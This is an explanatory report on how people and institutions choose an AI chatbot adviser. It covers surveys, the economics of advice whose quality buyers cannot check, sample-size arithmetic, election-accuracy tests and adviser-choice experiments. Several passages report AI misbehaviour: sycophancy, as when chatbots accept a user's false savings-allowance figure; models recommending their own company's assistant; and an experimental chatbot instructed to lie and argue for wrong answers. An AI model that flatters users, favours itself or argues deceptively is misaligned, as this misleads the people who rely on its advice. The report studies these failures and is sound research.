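# How People and Institutions Choose Which AI Model to Trust for Advice

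## Why it is hard to tell a good AI adviser from a bad one

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a friend, and hospitals, law firms and governments buy AI systems to advise their staff or the public. Many such products exist and some are better than others, so somebody has to decide which one to consult. Here, "adviser" means any person or AI system whose answer someone uses in making a decision.

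Asking AI chatbots for advice is common in the US. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 20% use them for "medical advice". Respondents in February saw one broad item instead of eight specific ones, so the lower figure is not evidence that use grew by June. The February survey also found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Use was concentrated on a few products. 44% of adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude.

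*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 31% of weekly users in Britain turn to chatbots at least occasionally for personal support, including help with important decisions. Of the 2,002 respondents, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health and 69% on legal matters. These figures are probably too high, because the respondents came from an online panel in December 2025 and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in an Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

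Among people Pew surveyed who use AI for health information, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't measure accuracy, because a patient can find a wrong explanation of a lab result very helpful.

### Choosing an adviser and relying on one

People easily confuse adviser choice, which is deciding which adviser to consult, with reliance, which is how far their final decision follows the advice. Much of the guidance on using AI is about reliance. People are told to check the answer, keep their own judgement, and trust the system only as far as it deserves. The ideal is calibrated trust, which means trusting an adviser more or less depending on how often it is right about the kind of question asked.

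Even users whose trust in an adviser perfectly matches its accuracy cannot fully make up for choosing a worse one. Suppose one adviser answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 85. A user who consults the weaker one and knows nothing about the subject cannot tell which 15 answers are wrong. The user's best policy is to follow all 100 and accept five more errors than the better adviser would have caused. Knowing the 85% figure helps the user decide when to get a second opinion, but that means choosing an adviser again. A user who knows something about the subject will catch some errors but also reject some good advice, and one who could catch every error would have little need for the adviser.

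Psychologists have found that people trust algorithms both too little and too much. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the human alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people choose between advisers by having participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and then stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

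Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In the founding study, *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and let them guess again. They measured reliance as "weight on advice", the distance a person's guess moved divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. It averaged 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the other.

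The two results conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts beforehand chose the model more often than the human. People started out willing to use the model, and seeing its mistakes put them off. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will abandon an adviser whose errors are easy to spot and stay with one whose errors are hidden, regardless of which is wrong more often.

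Hidden errors also cause harm through automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Trials with doctors have measured this bias. It is a failure in how people rely on an adviser, but choosing a poor adviser exposes them to more errors.

### Why using the advice does not settle the question

With most purchases, buyers notice a bad choice and can correct it. Economists classify goods by when buyers can tell. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine as an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, typically a repair service, where the buyer may never learn whether the purchase was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006),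 in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the problem to customers not knowing what they need. A driver can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. This ignorance seems to hurt customers. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

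Advice on consequential questions is often a credence good in this sense. If a chatbot tells someone that a mole doesn't need a doctor's attention and nothing has happened a year later, the advice may have been sound, the person may have been lucky, or the problem may not have appeared yet. A tenant who asks what a clause in the lease means won't find out how a court would read it unless a dispute over it goes to court, and few disputes do.

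*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) applies the theory to language models, which take the expert's place in the market and whose knowledge the customer cannot adequately assess. The theory fits only in part, because the classic models are about cheating. In them, the mechanic knows what is wrong but sells too much work or too little, or bills for work he never did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability in a footnote, and in Erlei's experimental markets every expert gets a correct diagnosis for free. With an AI adviser, much of the doubt is about ability. The system may give a wrong answer even when its maker gains nothing from it, and may state it as confidently as a right one.

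Human professions have institutions that spare the client much of the judging. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, make the point for law: licensing, ethical duties and liability stand behind a lawyer's advice, and nothing comparable stands behind a general-purpose chatbot's. The assessing falls to the user. They collected 153 accounts on Reddit, a discussion site, by people who had used AI on a legal matter of their own. Only 17.3% reported checking the output independently, whether against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. (The true share may be higher, since people can check without mentioning it.)

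In one of those accounts, a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the relevant law. The tenant had every reason to be pleased with the adviser, but the outcome does little to prove that the advice was correct. The landlord's response is evidence that the letter looked serious, and it would have looked just as serious if it had misstated the law.

People seldom learn whether advice was correct in the cases where knowing would matter most. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, list the reasons. People consult chatbots about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice come late. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's suggestions, and some interpersonal and political questions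 never get a decisive answer. Users can, however, quickly tell whether a spreadsheet formula works and so learn which chatbot writes better ones, but that chatbot may not be better on drug interactions.

### What people can go by

People and institutions can seldom see an AI adviser's quality directly, so they rely on signals, meaning anything observable that they take as evidence of quality. Each of the usual signals could be informative, but only if a certain condition holds.

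| Signal | What would make it informative |
|---|---|
| Price | Good advice costs more to produce, or buyers who can judge quality pay more for it |
| Familiarity | People drop advisers that fail them, so the ones they still know are the survivors |
| Default (the option a person gets without choosing) | Whoever set it compared the alternatives for accuracy |
| Colleagues' recommendation | The colleagues ask similar questions and have checked the answers |
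| Ranking | The tests or votes behind it reward correct answers to the chooser's kind of question |
| Brand | The maker loses business when its advice turns out wrong |
| Anecdote | Failures reach the listener as readily as successes |
| Own experience | The user finds out which answers were correct, and has enough of them |
| Stated track record | Someone other than the maker measured it, on cases the maker did not pick |

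Nearly all of these conditions depend on somebody having checked the answers. With a credence good, such checking is rare, and signals of quality can multiply without it. Suppose an employer installs an assistant because it comes with software the firm already has. The staff grow used to it and recommend it to one another, so the product is now the default, familiar and recommended by colleagues. All three signals result from one purchasing decision, though a newcomer could take them for separate pieces of evidence.

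Many people treat price as a cost, not as a sign of quality. In a Pew survey, 22% of US adults said they use chatbots to get health information at little or no cost.

A stated track record comes closest to what a chooser wants to know, and people seem to respond to it. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed experiments that had been interpreted as showing that patients always prefer a human. They did so only when the human and the AI had equal records. When participants knew that the AI had done better, they preferred the AI. This is sensible, but it also means that a maker can win customers with a flattering number, so it matters a good deal who measured the record.

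### How many checked answers it takes

Suppose the feedback problem went away and a user could learn the truth about every answer. How many answers would it take to tell an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time? The calculation is this report's own and uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (its "power") and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two are equally good:

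n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much luck affects single answers from the two advisers. The divisor is the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The result is about 680 checked answers *from each adviser*. Someone who asks one health question a week would need thirteen years to collect that many from a single chatbot. Products change sooner than that. The model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a February 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is already obsolete.

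On the same assumptions, if a user puts twenty questions to each adviser and checks every answer, the weaker adviser will come out ahead about 23% of the time and tie another 17%. About 29 answers from each are enough to tell an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, so a brief trial can expose a very bad adviser. But it won't reliably separate a good adviser from a slightly worse one, and the differences between most serious contenders may well be that small.

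Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. If someone doesn't know which of two chatbots is the one with 90% accuracy, hearing that one of them got a friend's question right raises the probability that it is the better one from 50% to 51%. Hearing instead that it got the question wrong lowers the probability to 40%, but such reports are rare. Among the Reddit reports that described a definite result, favourable ones outnumbered unfavourable ones by roughly 20 to 1. Owens and colleagues warn that posters may be more likely to share successes, and that nobody verified the outcomes.

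In principle, an institution is better placed to tell them apart. A large hospital can gather 680 cases quickly and has staff who can judge the answers, but at ten minutes per answer, checking both advisers would take about 227 hours.

Fewer questions are needed if both advisers answer the same ones, because neither can then draw an easier set. The reduction depends on how much their mistakes overlap, and there is none if their mistakes are unrelated. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, about 300 questions are enough. Where each question has a single correct answer, the checker can also skip every question on which the two agree, since agreement cannot favour either. That leaves between 30 and 55 answers to look up. Checking only the disagreements shows which adviser is better but not how often either one is right, which a patient deciding whether to skip the doctor also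 needs to know.

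## Consumers in Britain and the United States: familiar, free and already installed

Few consumers check a large number of answers before they settle on a chatbot. For *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, the polling company Yonder asked 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 why they had started using each AI tool they used to search for information. The most common reason for every tool was that it was free.

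After that, the reasons differed by tool. Among ChatGPT users, 46% took it up because it was well known and 37% because they were curious. Among Microsoft Copilot users, 34% had already used it at work. For Gemini and Meta AI, 27% and 26% of users said it was the default option in an app they were using. Quality of results was not a top reason for choosing any of the tools. The share of users who mentioned it ranged from 19% for Meta AI to 29% for DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with ChatGPT at 28%.

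The leading chatbots all have a free version, so price helps explain why people use a chatbot at all, but not why they choose one over another. Among people who search with AI, 19% said they often or always use it as a substitute for advice from a healthcare professional, 17% for advice from a financial professional and 13% for advice from a legal one. Someone weighing a chatbot against a solicitor's bill has little reason to care which chatbot they use. Their choice of chatbot is better explained by which names they had heard and which software they already had.

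Yonder asked about starting to use a tool, which people do before they have seen many of its answers. Quality could still matter later if people try several tools and keep the best. Some do try several, but 37% of users of ChatGPT, the most popular tool, used no other AI search tool, compared with about one in ten for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. ChatGPT's users are therefore the least likely to have another tool's answers to compare. Among people who search with AI, only 23% often or always check one tool's results against another's.

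### How the popular tools did in an expert test

In the same month, Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including members of its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility meant giving clear warnings, such as a prompt to see a doctor.

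Perplexity, a less familiar search tool, scored highest, at 71%. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, scored 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. ChatGPT ranked fifth although almost half of UK adults had used it, more than twice as many as had used any other AI search tool.

Users could not have caught some of the mistakes themselves. Which? asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the allowance was only £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Anyone who asks that question in earnest believes the figure is right and will probably think the tool was helpful. Copilot also wrongly said that passengers could get a full refund for any cancelled or delayed flight, and Meta AI gave the wrong timings and amounts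 for delay compensation.

The errors are stronger evidence than the ranking. Which? did not report in its press release how much the marks varied, but if two tools' marks on the same question typically differed by 20 points in either direction, the average gap over 40 questions would have a margin of error of about 6 points. On that assumption, the four tools that scored between 68% and 71% can't be reliably ranked against each other, ChatGPT is only just distinguishable from Perplexity, and Meta AI is clearly behind all the others.

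The scores have other weaknesses. They combine accuracy with clarity and warnings, so a correct answer without a warning loses marks. An AI Overview appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, and those may have been the easier ones. Which? did not test Claude. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, so the scores are not a sound basis for choosing a chatbot today.

The old models are the right ones for judging how people chose in September 2025, though. Meta AI, the only tool that clearly scored worse than the rest, was also the least trusted: 60% of its users trusted its results a fair amount or a lot, compared with 70% to 72% for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Users may have noticed its weaker performance in ordinary use, since a small number of answers could be enough to reveal it, or people who dislike Facebook may trust anything from Meta less. Users' trust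 did not help distinguish between the other three. ChatGPT's users were more likely than Copilot's to say they had chosen their tool for its quality (28% against 20%), although Copilot's score was, if anything, better.

### What Americans have heard of, use and rely on

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults in June 2026 who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works for Profound, which sells companies services related to their visibility in AI answers and so has an interest in a market where several assistants matter. The respondents came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and Zou weighted the results to match the ages and education of American AI users. The "main assistant" in the table is the one that handles most of a person's tasks.

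| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% |

Perplexity had come top in the British test nine months earlier, but fewer than half of these AI users had heard of it, so most could not have considered using it.

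ChatGPT has slightly more users than Gemini, but about two thirds of them made it their main assistant, compared with about a third of Gemini's users. This could be because ChatGPT gives better answers, or because people started with it and never found a reason to switch. As in Britain, most users don't pay. Among ChatGPT's users, 32% had a paid plan of any kind, compared with 18% of Gemini's.

Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43% named more than one when Zou asked for their main assistant in each of six categories of task. Splitting work makes sense if assistants are good at different things, and users may have noticed such a difference in coding. Claude had 7% of users overall but 33% in coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%.

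People who write code or ask for spreadsheet formulas soon see whether an answer works, so familiarity may matter less to them. This is only suggestive, because they may also know more about AI products, and some use whatever their employer pays for. Copilot has its niche because employers and schools supply it. They provide 72% of its paid plans, and its share is roughly twice as high in work tasks as in personal ones.

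### Whether using an assistant makes people trust it

Zou claims that trust in these products is "earned through use rather than reputation", based partly on a ranking. Among people who ranked both products in a pair, Claude beat ChatGPT by 59 to 41 and Gemini by 66 to 34. ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60 to 40 and Copilot by 61 to 39, and Gemini beat Copilot by 57 to 43.

Zou treats trust here as confidence that a provider will handle information responsibly, which is closer to privacy than to accuracy. Roughly 60% of respondents did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. The paired comparisons also exclude anyone who left one of the two providers off their ranking, even if they did so out of distrust. The usage figures imply that at least 1,260 respondents had used both ChatGPT and Gemini, but only 1,081 ranked both.

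Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted providers, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the share was 54% among non-users and about 78% among users. Users trusted the two products about equally, and the gap between users and non-users was larger for Claude mostly because fewer non-users trusted it.

These figures could arise without anybody's trust changing. Suppose people form an opinion of Claude before trying it and never revise it. Zou's percentages would then imply that 58% of those who already trusted Claude took it up, compared with 23% of those who did not. That is a believable difference for a product that most people have to seek out. For ChatGPT, the figures would be 90% and 76%. Nearly everyone in the sample uses ChatGPT, so there is less room for selection and the gap should be smaller, as it is in the data.

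People who make Claude their main assistant also differ from other users in ways that have nothing to do with its answers. Their average age is 33, compared with 38 for ChatGPT's main users and 42 for Gemini's, and the share earning over $100,000 is 20 percentage points higher than among Gemini's. High earners tend to trust AI brands more. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published for the polling company Morning Consult, reports that average net trust in AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) was 23.7 points among people earning $100,000 or more and 11.7 among all adults. People who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped would count as non-users, which further widens the gap in trust between users and non-users.

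In Zou's survey, Claude's users trusted it far more than other people did. Zou concedes in the conclusion that a single survey cannot show whether use raises trust or trusting people take up the product, and proposes a trial or a study that follows people over time.

Even if a trial found that trust rose with use, the trust would be deserved only if it rose because users had found the answers to be correct, and many users don't check. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 people in the US and Britain. F-Secure sells security software, so it gains if people worry about chatbots, but the results are plausible. Among users, 47.3% said that if a response sounds right they don't question it further, and 33.2% had trusted an answer because it sounded confident. The most common reason for not checking, given by 37.5%, was having no reliable source to check against.

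### Trusted brands and correct answers about voting

Most Americans have no opinion about most AI companies. Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing. Laughlin reports that in March and April 2026, 73% had no view on Anthropic, which makes Claude, 68% had none on Perplexity, and 44% had none on OpenAI. The name also matters. Net trust was 18 points for ChatGPT but 9 for OpenAI, the company that makes it.

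Trust does not seem to drive use either. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and had fallen to 8.5 by April 2026, while use kept rising. Over the year, net trust rose six points for Gemini but fell for seven of the ten brands.

Voting rules are a good test of whether a trusted brand gives accurate answers, because the answers can be checked against official sources. The rules are also hard for a chatbot to get right. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines and procedures differ between states and even counties, and change with every election. A voter who gets last year's rule can miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place.

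*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test, and the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going on the wrong day. About a tenth of ChatGPT's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a third of Claude's.

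An earlier test had similar results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, and marked the answers against official sources. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the questions accurately and completely, Gemini 84% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%. Answers that left out a necessary step also failed, so Claude's other 36% were not necessarily all false. Across all six models, 16% of the English answers were incomplete and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. The 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error, with 150 answers from each model, is about 9 points. However, the researchers deliberately chose difficult states, with recent changes in the law or a history of disputes.

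The table shows these results beside brand trust. Because so many people have no opinion, the trust column, calculated from Morning Consult's figures, gives the share of those with an opinion who trust the brand. For ChatGPT and Claude, people rated the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Assistant | Trust the brand, of those with an opinion | Accurate and complete, June | Wrong or outdated, October |
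|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 84% | no figure given |
| Copilot | 70% | not tested | 1 in 4 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 65% | 64% | 1 in 3 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 58% | 89% | 1 in 10 |
| Meta AI | 56% | 61% | not tested |

A voter who went by brand trust would have done well with Gemini and rightly avoided Meta AI, but would have wrongly preferred Copilot and Claude to ChatGPT. A voter who went by Zou's head-to-head rankings would have started with Claude. Five products are too few to rule out some connection between trust and accuracy, but any connection was too weak to guide a choice.

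Even within the subject of elections, which model gives better advice depends on the question. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions that contained false or disputed claims, such as claims about voting machines. Gemini hedged on 18% of those and Claude on no more than 4%, although Gemini had been much better on deadlines and documents. When the researchers asked the practical questions in Spanish, Gemini's accuracy fell by more than 20 points and GPT-5.5's by 7, which opened a wide gap between two models that had been close in English. A friend's accurate report about Gemini may therefore be of little use to someone who asks it about something else or in another language.

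How testers reach a model may also affect its score. In the June test, the researchers reached every model except Meta's through developer interfaces, which let other software call a model directly and may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their consumer apps. Anthropic says its deployed models run with extra monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) to reduce election-related abuse. Reducing abuse is different from correcting an out-of-date deadline, but a system prompt can also affect ordinary answers, so Claude might do better in its own app. The interface is unlikely to fully explain the June result, though, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini were tested the same way, also with web search on, and did far better.

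A brand name also covers several models. Sonnet 4.6 was the free Claude model, but someone who trusts Claude may be thinking of a paid one. Sometimes the company decides which model answers, as OpenAI did when it removed ChatGPT's model menu in August 2025.

### Asking an AI which AI to use

Someone who can't decide between assistants may ask the one that is already open. In autumn 2026, Parikh asked 102 models to recommend a brand in each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers (*How Language Models Learn Taste*, 2026). When the category was AI assistants, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%. Parikh reports that models favour their own company's assistant but not its other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Chrome and Google search less often than other labs' models did.

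People learn almost nothing from a recommendation that is nearly the same every time they ask. It can also reinforce the default. Someone who has Gemini because it came with an app, and who asks Gemini which assistant to use, is likely to be advised to keep it and may mistake that advice for a second opinion. It is unclear how many people choose an assistant this way, but 35.3% of the users in the F-Secure survey had used AI to fact-check AI.

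The wording of the question also changes the answer. When Parikh asked the models to name an AI assistant, the most common answer was Siri, Apple's voice assistant. When he asked them to recommend one, it was ChatGPT, and when he then asked which one they would pick, it was Claude. He notes that self-preference inflates Claude's place in those results. His one-line questions gave no hint of what the person needed, so a fuller question might get a more useful reply. He used Claude to help run the tests, build the analysis and draft the paper, though the 92% figure does not reflect well on Claude.

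Asking a rival's model avoids the self-preference, but the recommendation may still be out of date. In a spot check, Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 the questions for all 42 categories with web search available, and it answered every one from memory. Answers from memory cannot reflect assistants or test results that appeared after the model's training.

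## Experiments on choosing between advisers: what people learn with and without feedback

Surveys show which assistants people chose, but not whether they would have chosen better after more experience with each one. Psychologists can test this in experiments because they build the advisers and know how often each is right.

Most of these experiments follow a design known as the judge-adviser system. The "judge", the person who has to decide, first answers a question alone and usually says how sure they are. An adviser then gives its own answer, and the judge gives a final one. Experimenters measure reliance by how far the judge's answer moves towards the advice. To measure choice as well, they add a final stage after the judge has had many rounds with each of two advisers. The judge still answers alone first, but then picks which adviser to hear from. Some judges get feedback after each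 question on whether the answer was correct, while others go straight on to the next question.

### Nine experiments with a free choice of adviser

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments of this kind and analyses the choices of 360 people. All the advisers were computer programs. In one task, participants saw two boxes of dots for about a third of a second and said which held more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time. In the other task, they dated twentieth-century events, such as Roger Bannister's four-minute mile. In most of the date experiments, people only had to say whether the event came before or after a given year, and they were right 59% of the time.

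Participants answered 60 questions with each adviser in the dots task and 10 to 15 in the dates task before they could choose between them. Some had one adviser that was right 80% of the time and another that was right about 60%. Others had two advisers of similar accuracy, one of which agreed with the participant's first answers more often. The rest had one accurate adviser and one that tended to agree with them. The table shows how often, on average, people picked the adviser named first.

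| Advisers on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% (no clear preference) | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (no clear preference) |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% (no clear preference) | 49% (no clear preference) | 83% |

People who got feedback picked the accurate adviser over the agreeing one 83% of the time, after no more than 15 questions with each. People without feedback had no preference overall, but many individuals did. Some always picked the accurate adviser and others always picked the agreeing one. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected people to prefer the agreeing adviser. They cannot say why people differed so much, because each person took part in only one experiment.

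When both advisers were about equally accurate, people without feedback preferred the one that agreed with them more often. This was a poor choice in the dates task, where participants' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points after advice from the adviser that agreed less often and by only 4 after advice from the other. An adviser that seldom disagrees gives people few chances to correct a mistake.

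Each group had only 28 to 64 people, so the percentages are rough. There is good evidence that feedback helps people find the accurate adviser, but weaker evidence that it removes their preference for advisers who agree with them, because the difference between 63% and 52% could be due to chance.

### Why agreement can stand in for accuracy

Choosing an adviser because it agrees with you looks like vanity, but it can be a sensible way to judge quality when you never see the right answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and the judge is right with probability *p*. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that the judge's being wrong on a question makes the adviser neither more nor less likely to be wrong on it. They agree when both are right, which has probability *ap*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1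 − *a*)(1 − *p*). Two people who are both wrong on a two-way question must have given the same answer. Therefore

agreement = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) gives this formula for how often a judge and an adviser agree. It can be rearranged as (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the judge's accuracy and *a* is the adviser's. If the judge does better than chance, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so more accurate advisers agree with the judge more often. The judge can then rank advisers by counting how often each one agrees.

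The method works better for judges who know more, as the table shows for advisers that are right 80% and 60% of the time.

| Judge is right | 80% adviser agrees | 60% adviser agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| 71% | 62.6% | 54.2% | 8.4 points |
| 59% | 55.4% | 51.8% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |

The 71% row describes the dots task, for which Jaquiery and Yeung report the same two agreement rates. The advisers differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8.4 points in agreement, which is hard to notice. By the same standard formula and error rates as in the earlier chatbot calculation, a judge needs about 80 questions with each adviser to tell them apart reliably when the right answers are shown, and about 540 when the judge can only count agreements. In the dates task, where the judges knew less and the weaker adviser was right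 59% of the time, counting agreements would take about 2,700 questions. Participants had 15, so it is not surprising that they failed to find the better adviser.

Judges can do better than simply counting how often an adviser agrees with them if they also consider how sure they were of their own answers. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees. If the judge's confidence is well founded, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right. Weighting by confidence also lets judges discover that an adviser is better than they are, because a good adviser agrees with them mostly on answers they were sure of and disagrees where they were guessing. Simple counting can't reveal this because it treats every disagreement as the adviser's mistake.

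People seem able to learn something about which advisers are accurate even without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung gave 46 people the dots task with four advisers, two of them right 80% of the time and two right 60% of the time. Each person heard from each adviser about 100 times. Half of the participants got feedback, but those who did not were still influenced more by the more accurate advisers, although their stated trust in the advisers differed less clearly. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the two groups, but with 23 people in each, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

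### When agreement misleads

All of this depends on the adviser and the judge making independent mistakes. If they don't, agreement can point to the worse adviser. On questions that the judge gets right, agreeing with the judge and being right are the same thing. On questions that the judge gets wrong, they are opposites. If *d* is the probability that the adviser is right on a question the judge gets wrong, then

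agreement − accuracy = (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*d*)

An adviser that repeats more than half of the judge's mistakes (*d* below one half) looks better than it is, and one that corrects more than half of them (*d* above one half) looks worse.

In the dots task, Jaquiery and Yeung programmed one adviser to agree with the participant 80% of the time, whether the participant was right or wrong, so it was right on only 62.6% of questions. The other adviser was right on 80% of questions and agreed on 62.6%. Anyone who chose by counting agreements would have picked the less accurate adviser. An adviser that repeated every answer the participant gave would agree 100% of the time and be exactly as accurate as the participant, but it would be useless because it would tell the participant nothing new.

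A chatbot may repeat its users' misconceptions because it learned them from text that people wrote, or because it adjusts its answers to what the user seems to believe. The tendency to affirm users' views whether or not they are right is known as sycophancy, and OpenAI's GPT-4o became its best-known example. In the Which? test, ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the user's false figure of £25,000 for a savings allowance.

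People use agreement with their own answers to judge software as well as human advisers. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. A machine-learning model then gave its own prediction. In the first 20 cases, which were ones most people felt sure about, the model agreed with the usual answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Nobody learned how accurate it was. On ten further cases, people relied more on a model that had agreed with them more. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, and reliance then depended mostly on that figure.

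Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on a model that shares those biases and too little on one that would correct them. Their participants were often confident in wrong answers, so giving more weight to a model's agreement with the answers people feel sure of does not remove the problem.

### Conversations with an AI that is always wrong

The advisers in these experiments gave answers without explaining them. A chatbot can explain itself and reply to objections, which might expose its mistakes or help to hide them. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments published in November 2026. Participants answered 30 two-way questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if the two were the same size. Participants then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five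 minutes each.

The adviser was a chatbot. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The researchers mainly measured how often participants then switched to the answer it defended.

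In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one that the participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer. Some students discussed the questions with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer.

| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
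|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, four questions were enough to make students much warier of the adviser that was always wrong. Without feedback, they followed it at least as often as the one that was always right. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

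The 67% figure is a sign of learning, but it also means that most of those students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. Four correct answers are a good reason to prefer that adviser to its rival, but not enough reason to believe everything it says next.

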